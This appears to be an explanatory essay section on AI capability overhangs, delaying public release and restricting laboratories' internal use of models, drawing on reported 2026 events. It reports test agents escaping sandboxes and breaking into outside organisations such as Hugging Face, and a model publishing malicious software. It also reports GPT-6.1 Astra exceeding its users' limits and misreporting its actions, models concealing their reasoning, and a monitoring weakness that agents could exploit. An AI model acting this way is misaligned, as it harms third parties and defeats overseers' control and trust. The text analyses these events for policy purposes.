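*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, applies the overhang argument to models that already exist. Its main concern is an AI that takes power for itself or for a small group. In its scenario, a company first uses a model internally to help build a more capable successor. If the first model has bad aims, it may pass them on. A safety check before the successor's public release comes too late, because the successor may already be able to deceive its testers or outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it.

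The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI takes over its company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence. By December, company and government leaders defer to the new system, which kills people only years later. In the story, the public's models are months behind, so few outsiders understand what is happening in time to act. The scenario explains the mechanism but is not evidence that events would happen this way.

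For deliberate misuse, the essay gives a different verdict for each period:

- In the near term, delay is good, because the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe stay out of misusers' hands.
- Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear. Public use reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare.
- In the long term, delay is probably bad, though not conclusively. If the worst dangers come from technologies that a future superintelligence invents, society's general readiness matters more than particular defences against hacking or disease.

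The author thinks attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusals can block biological attacks with less harm to defenders. Anthropic's first biology filter for Claude Fable 5 stopped many ordinary researchers, which casts doubt on the second claim.

The essay also discusses keeping the public permanently behind, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This might be the best strategy against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and require lasting discipline, and if it failed, a society unused to strong models would get them all at once.

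The author tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The author believes Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because models at that level pose little risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, reached the public 105 days later. This compromise partly addresses the essay's complaint. Ordinary users can learn what the new class of model does in most subjects, but most defenders still cannot use its full hacking ability to prepare.

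### Competitors, and what the time is for

Release also helps competitors, which is plausibly its biggest drawback, according to the essay. Other developers can use a public model to automate their own research, or train on its answers. Both bring dangerous systems closer and shrink the leader's advantage. Filters on AI research, such as those Anthropic put on Fable 5, might reduce the problem. The essay offers a guess, without measurements, that the benefits of release are still larger.

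The other main reply is that delay has value if people use the time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case for what he calls capability restraint, though he is discussing slower development rather than later release. He argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, even if other AIs do most of the work, and that a developer with a lead can use part of that lead to work on safety before building the next system.

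Carlsmith compares the benefit of waiting with the risks people face in the meantime. He assumes that an average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, and that humanity faces a risk of about 0.1% a year from catastrophes unrelated to AI. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. He does not think it justifies waiting indefinitely, and he lists overhangs among the drawbacks of delay, because built-up progress could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to it.

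Similarly, delaying a finished model by another month is worthwhile if what defenders accomplish in that month outweighs the benefits users lose and the larger jump in capability at release. In Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers patched them, so giving defenders access does not by itself make a delay worthwhile.

Carlsmith points out that a developer acting alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind, so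 most developers have far less than 27 months.

Carlsmith's position is closer to the essay's than the titles suggest, since both would accept a slowdown in development that gives people time to make AI safer. A company that delays release while its researchers race ahead with the withheld model is not restraining development in Carlsmith's sense, and it widens the gap the essay warns about.

### Which premises can be measured

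The overhang argument needs five premises, some much easier to check than others.

| Premise | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Laboratories' best models are well ahead of public ones | Run both on the same tests |
| The gap will close suddenly | Record the size of each step when a model is released, stolen or matched |
| People prepare mainly for models they can use | Compare organisations with and without early access |
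| One large jump does more harm than several small ones | No direct test, though past releases are a rough guide |
| Release does not help competitors too much | Trace how much of their progress comes from using or copying released models |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the first premise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

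In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's report to make daily comparisons between the best internal model and the best public one from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, or 5.4 points when he counted the weeks in which Fable 5 was offline. These are one reader's estimates from a chart, and they probably understate the gap in hacking and biology, because a general index counts abilities that Fable 5's filters restrict on those subjects.

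The gap also hides how fast AI is improving. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including the internal models rules out that reading. This supports Christiano's claim that an overhang leads people to underestimate AI, although here the cause is secrecy rather than a missing training method.

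At 1.9 times the old pace of progress, withholding a model for three months creates a capability gap that would previously have taken 5.7 months to develop. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings about this figure: the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

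The second premise has weaker support. In 2026 the gaps tended to close in stages. Anthropic, for example, followed Mythos Preview with a filtered public model and later gave security professionals wider access. The theft of a model could still close a gap suddenly.

Much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement and on a company with a commercial interest in secrecy.

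### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with many safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the open internet. According to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal infrastructure, then operated for three days inside the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An August investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The Korea Times' *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026) adds that the breach apparently spread to a second company.

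On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

| Model involved | Developer | Status in July 2026 |
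|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Released to at least the customers approved in June |
| Unnamed model | OpenAI | Unreleased |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Selected partners only |
| Unnamed internal model | Anthropic | Unreleased |

The incidents strongly support the claim that limits on public access do not reduce risk inside the laboratory. Neither OpenAI's identity checks nor Fable 5's fallback applied to the companies' own evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI's incidents came largely from internal evaluation, not from customers.

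The comparison with customers is not entirely fair, because the test agents had hacking tasks and fewer safeguards. Customers' agents might cause similar incidents under those conditions, so the public limits may partly explain why they had not. The problem was also not confined to secret models, since both companies' incidents involved a model that some customers already had. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, called the Hugging Face break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On that view, strengthening the sandbox was more important than making the model less capable.

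In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of his reasons. That month another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also suspended internal use of them until 1 October. Training later resumed without internet access.

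OpenAI's wider review of its agents found further unauthorised activity, and the company informed more than 100 organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists targets including Australia's public health insurance system, two US government websites and a German coding forum. Agents had also posted more than 50 images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites.

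### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld from users, kept for training

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but worse at staying within its users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

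Most of the year's restrictions were aimed at misuse, but OpenAI withheld this model because of failure. OpenAI's tests support the claim that deploying less capability reduces failure in this case, since customers kept GPT-6 Astra, which was less capable but more honest about its work and better at staying within its limits. Greater capability does not always lead to more failure. Tom's Hardware reports that in an earlier OpenAI test of agents operating computers, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and keeping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle.

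Engadget reports that, after the decision, OpenAI would investigate the cause, continue to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and train it with rewards for better behaviour. A base model is the general model that a developer trains further to make a product, so the fault may lie in the later training rather than the base. If so, reusing the base is sensible. By the end of November, customers had GPT-6.2 Astra.

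To find and fix the fault, OpenAI still has to run models that may misbehave, often with access to tools. Jain said that development should be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A higher standard for release is reasonable because a released model can harm more people, but that standard did not protect the people at Hugging Face, who were not OpenAI's users. OpenAI did not tell ITPro whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

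### Using weaker models inside the laboratory

Under graduated capability, laboratory staff would use the weakest adequate model for routine work, such as fixing ordinary code, and would need a specific reason to use the strongest. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can withdraw its best models from its own staff, at least briefly. Three proposals would require some version of this for AI research.

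Brinton would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their internal research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period before any other internal use. The developer would file a hash of the model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait for a set period, which would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to as many as 90. In an emergency, the auditor could approve one version early. The post also cites an idea from the AI Futures Project that only AIs trained at least nine months ago should assist with AI research.

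Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and releases it on day 105, which is how long passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

| Rule | First use in AI research | Researchers' lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | 105 days |
| 10-day wait | Day 10 | 95 days |
| 90-day wait | Day 90 | 15 days |
| Released models only | Day 105 | None |
| Nine-month lag | About day 274 | None |

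Each rule could change the release date. Brinton's would give a company a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because its researchers could not use the model until it was released. This would shrink the overhang but increase the risk of misuse. A waiting period creates less pressure to release early. The developer can also train the next version during it, which annawang allows partly to avoid an overhang in training methods.

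A rule for AI research would probably not have prevented the July break-ins, because they happened during testing, and annawang explicitly exempts safety tests. Some exemption is unavoidable, because a developer has to test its strongest model to learn how well it hacks, and has to turn off the safeguards to learn what it does without them. For these tests, developers have to limit access by using a network with no route to the internet and keeping real passwords out of reach, and they need monitoring that the agents cannot switch off.

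Those limits also need outside checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that in many cases companies have not deployed internal safeguards at all.

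Restricting internal use would also slow developers down. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration comes from using AI. If the company now improves its models at 1.9 times the old pace, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without any AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic would slow down less than that if its researchers could still use publicly released models. People who want AI development to slow down would see this as a benefit, but a company would fall behind any rivals that did not follow the same rule.

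That makes voluntary adoption unlikely. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may already cover models that a company never releases. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards for risky internal uses of advanced models as well as for public releases.

Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that, by late November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Unnamed sources said that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. Under Brinton's rule, a model too dangerous for the public could not be used for AI research either. According to METR, Anthropic staff were already using unreleased models for that work.
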